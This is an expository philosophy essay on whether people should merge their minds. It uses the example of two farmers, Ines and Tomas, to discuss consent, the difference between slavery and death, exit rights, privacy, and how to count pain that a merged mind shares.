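Achievement gives people a reason to share beliefs and plans, whether or not they share experiences. People are not very good at solving problems alone, and science increasingly depends on large teams in which no single member understands the whole result. Danaher and Petersen reject the objection that an achievement is valuable only if individual people accomplish it, arguing that finding a cure for cancer matters far more than who finds it. That seems right, but it supports merging only if a merged group would find more cures than a well-organised team of separate people, and teams can already do a lot by talking.

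Danaher and Petersen's argument from impartiality draws on Parfit and on Buddhist thought. They argue that believing in a separate self encourages greed, pride and bias towards oneself. Parfit wrote that his own belief had been like living in a glass tunnel, whose walls disappeared when he changed his mind. If people merged, they would no longer favour themselves over one another. Danaher and Petersen concede that individualism also supports virtues such as courage, charity and a sense of responsibility, and that many people may find it hard to give up. A merged Ines and Tomas would stop competing with each other but could be as selfish as anyone towards people in the next valley, so only a merger of everybody would remove partiality altogether. Merging is also not necessary for giving up the belief in a separate self, since Parfit did so without merging with anyone.

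Finally, a merger might make life more meaningful, though critics worry that life would have no point without individuals to live it. Most secular theories locate meaning in satisfying experiences, in valuable results such as truth and beauty, or in both, and a collective could have all of these. On Robert Nozick's account, meaning comes from going beyond one's own limits and joining something larger. Danaher and Petersen add that a collective could last much longer than a human body, as companies outlive their founders. But Ines would gain a longer life only if she survived the merger.

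### Slavery, death or neither?

An obvious objection to merging is that regimes putting the group above the individual have caused enormous suffering. Danaher and Petersen reply that these regimes were not trying to create a single mind, and that much of the suffering came from forcing people to take part, which is why they insist on consent.

People deciding whether to join a merger still live in a world of individuals, so they are entitled to its protections, including being asked for consent, even if individuals will have no moral standing afterwards. It is harder to say whether anyone's consent would be valid, because many people think that nobody can validly agree to become a slave.

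In Danaher and Petersen's view, slavery is so terrible because the slave can't undo the agreement and remains a separate person who has lost her freedom. If Ines remained an individual within the hivemind, she could and should be free to withdraw. If her individuality dissolved, nobody would remain in captivity, and her choice would be closer to voluntary euthanasia or suicide. Anyone who thinks a person can rationally choose to die should then accept that a person can rationally choose to merge. Ines would lose less by merging than by dying, because parts of her mind would continue within the collective. Danaher and Petersen still advise people to try moderate degrees of merging before doing anything irreversible.

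This reasoning covers mergers that go as planned. Zohny and Savulescu describe a failed merger in which one mind dominates what the pair says and does and the other is "locked out". If Tomas controlled both bodies while Ines could only watch, she would keep her individuality but lose her freedom, as a slave does. She might have no way of telling anyone. People who consent to a merger therefore can't be sure whether they are risking something like slavery or something like death.

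Domination could also be subtle. Zohny and Savulescu's main character, Sarah, is a hobbyist who wears electrodes that let her and her partner send each other simple thoughts and influence each other's moods. Suppose her partner secretly stimulates brain areas that affect attachment and willingness to take risks whenever she starts to doubt the relationship. She feels more attached and assumes the feeling is her own. In one respect, such abuse might be easier to prove than ordinary coercive control, which often leaves no record. The law could require manufacturers to log every use of the device and warn users about unauthorised ones, although a skilled partner might hack the software.

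### Does the power to leave change the answer?

Suppose Ines thinks a merger has a 0.7 chance of going well, which she values at 10, and a 0.3 chance of going badly, which she values at −30. Without a way out, its expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

so she should refuse. If she could leave a bad merger after losing only 5, the expected value would rise to 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, and she should accept.

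That assumes she would still want to leave. A bad merger might change her values so much that she was content with it. If she had only an even chance of using the exit when she needed it, the merger would be worth 7 − 0.3 × 17.5 = 1.75. If the chance were below about 27%, she would do better to refuse.

Ines could try to protect herself with an advance directive, a document that sets out what should happen to someone who later can't decide for herself. It might require doctors to end the merger if she abandoned certain core values. Zohny and Savulescu illustrate a problem with this approach through a patient who has electrodes implanted in her brain to treat Parkinson's disease. She asks in advance that the treatment preserve her personality. It stops her tremors but makes her impulsive and gives her new interests. When doctors offer to reverse the changes, she refuses because she likes who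 she has become. It is unclear whether they should follow her earlier request or her present refusal, and the same dilemma would arise if the merged farmer rejected Ines's directive.

Ines may find it difficult to choose rationally, because she has to judge the merger by her present values while knowing that it may replace them. Some philosophers argue that nobody can know enough to choose such a change rationally. A trial fusion would help her less than it seems to, since it might alter the person who has to judge it.

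Leaving might not restore what she had, either. Parfit imagines people who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. If the farmers did this, there would be two people again in spring, but each might quasi-remember both lives and hold the same blended opinions. An exit is worth much more if the link keeps the original minds intact. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a fully merged couple who turn back into their original selves for a few hours each week. The merged mind wants antidepressants, but one or both of the originals don't. If Ines and Tomas separated this way every Sunday, they could review the merger by their old values. They would still have to agree before merging whether the originals, who would exist for only a few hours a week, could overrule the merged person.

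Some disputes need no new principles. If one partner in a linked couple wants to "divorce", Zohny and Savulescu doubt that anyone should have to go on sharing experiences, although the other partner's interests also count. If one partner wants to talk about a shared memory that the other considers private, their dispute is much like that of a couple who disagree about what to tell their friends about a holiday. Zohny and Savulescu conclude that medical ethics can keep its focus on the individual patient as long as each patient's interests can be identified.

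Privacy is a bigger problem for this approach than the example of a quarrel over a holiday suggests, because after a holiday Ines and Tomas each still have thoughts the other has never heard. Someone whose partner can watch her thinking may feel constantly scrutinized, even if she agreed to it, and Zohny and Savulescu want researchers to study how this affects mental health. Being watched could also make it harder for her to leave. People often need to think about ending a relationship for some time before they say so, and Ines could not do that if Tomas noticed her first doubt.

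### How many times does a shared pain count?

Outsiders have to decide how much weight to give a merged mind. They could count it as one individual, count it as the number of people who formed it, or ignore the number of individuals and consider how much experience there is. The choice makes little difference when people are separate, because each pain normally belongs to exactly one person.

Suppose Ines and Tomas share the tissue that processes sensations from one hand, so when a sluice gate slams on that hand, both feel a single pain of strength 8. Two strangers each have a separate pain of strength 5. A doctor has enough painkiller for only one pair.

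| Method | Farmers | Strangers | Whom to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each sufferer | 8 + 8 = 16 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Farmers |
| Count each pain | 8 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Strangers |

Counting sufferers seems fairer here, because Ines and Tomas are both in severe pain, and knowing that it was the same pain would be little consolation to either of them.

But when minds overlap almost completely, counting each sufferer separately gives absurd results. Ines would still be conscious without any one of her cells, so she might already contain a huge number of overlapping subjects that share nearly all their experiences. A large man would contain more of them than a small man, so the same bruise would be worse for the large man. If there are so many subjects, it makes more sense to count their shared pain once.

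One way to reconcile the two cases is to count each experience once but look more closely at what makes pain bad. Much of its unpleasantness may come from the rest of a person's mind. Ines is afraid she won't be able to work, and Tomas remembers an old injury. They share the sensation in the hand but not these reactions. Suppose that of the 8 units of badness each farmer suffers, 2 belong to the shared sensation and 6 to that farmer's own reactions. The total is

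2 + 6 + 6 = 14

and the doctor should treat the farmers. If they shared almost everything, with 7.9 units in common and 0.1 each of their own, the total would be 8.1, and the doctor should treat the strangers.

Some evidence supports this view of unpleasantness. People enjoy frightening films and exhausting climbs, and the taste of ketchup seems to please one of the Hogan twins and disgust the other. But some pains seem awful regardless of what else the person is thinking or feeling. If the shared tissue produced most of the unpleasantness, the two methods would conflict again. Critics of counting pains would then object that a pain is bad only because it is bad for someone.

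Whether people ought to merge could also depend on how we count pain and happiness. Suppose two patients each need an agonising operation, and doctors can fuse their minds for the duration so that there is only one stream of pain. This halves the suffering if the doctors count pains, but achieves nothing if they count patients. The same question arises for happiness. If two farmers with a happiness of 7 each fused permanently into one person with a happiness of 9, the total would fall from 14 to 9, although both might have wanted the merger. Someone who cared only about the total could object unless the merged person was at least twice as happy as each farmer had been, or lived much longer.

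Matching experiences in separate brains are a different case. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in exactly the same state would have two experiences rather than share one. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no suffering. On this view, if Ines and Tomas had exactly similar pains without sharing any tissue, there would be two pains to relieve.

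Bostrom also argues that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. If a computation runs on unreliable parts, or partly in parallel, it can produce a fraction of an additional experience. If partly merging two computers resulted in 1.5 pains of strength 8, the total pain would be 12. This claim is about how much experience exists, so it could be true even if the number of subjects were indeterminate.

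Treating a merged mind as one individual is simplest when the merger is complete. Zohny and Savulescu would regard a couple who spoke with one mind and had one coherent set of desires as a single patient. That patient would raise unusual questions, such as which of two bodies should swallow the antidepressant, and whether it would be acceptable to let one body waste away. For incomplete mergers, Danaher and Petersen suggest that moral importance shifts by degrees from the members to the collective. That could be dangerous in practice, because a dominant partner would have a motive to claim that the other had already dissolved. It would be safer to keep treating Ines as a separate person as long as there was a reasonable chance that she was one.

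### Wanting a result, or wanting to be there

Suppose a merger would increase the valley's harvest by a fifth but erase all of Ines's memories. If she cared only about the harvest, like the goal-directed agents Bostrom describes, she would accept, whether or not the merged farmer was still Ines. If she wanted to go on living her life, she would probably refuse. Suppose instead that a merger left the harvest unchanged but let the two farmers keep their memories and feel each other's joys. Someone who wanted a closer companion might agree, while an agent that cared only about the harvest would have no reason to.

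Most people want both to achieve things and to be there when they happen, as Parfit's example of a socialist shows. If the socialist fuses with a Conservative, each party loses one loyal voter, so the balance between them stays the same. An agent that cared only about the election result would be indifferent to the fusion, but the socialist dreads it because he doesn't want to become someone who no longer cares about socialism.

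The two kinds of chooser would also want different contracts. A person who cared about continuing to exist would probably insist on a way out, preferably one that would work even if they no longer wanted to leave. For an agent that cared only about the harvest, a partner's right to leave would be a drawback, because much of the benefit of merging comes from not having to police each other. If Tomas could take back his orchard whenever another valley offered him better terms, Ines would have to start watching him again.
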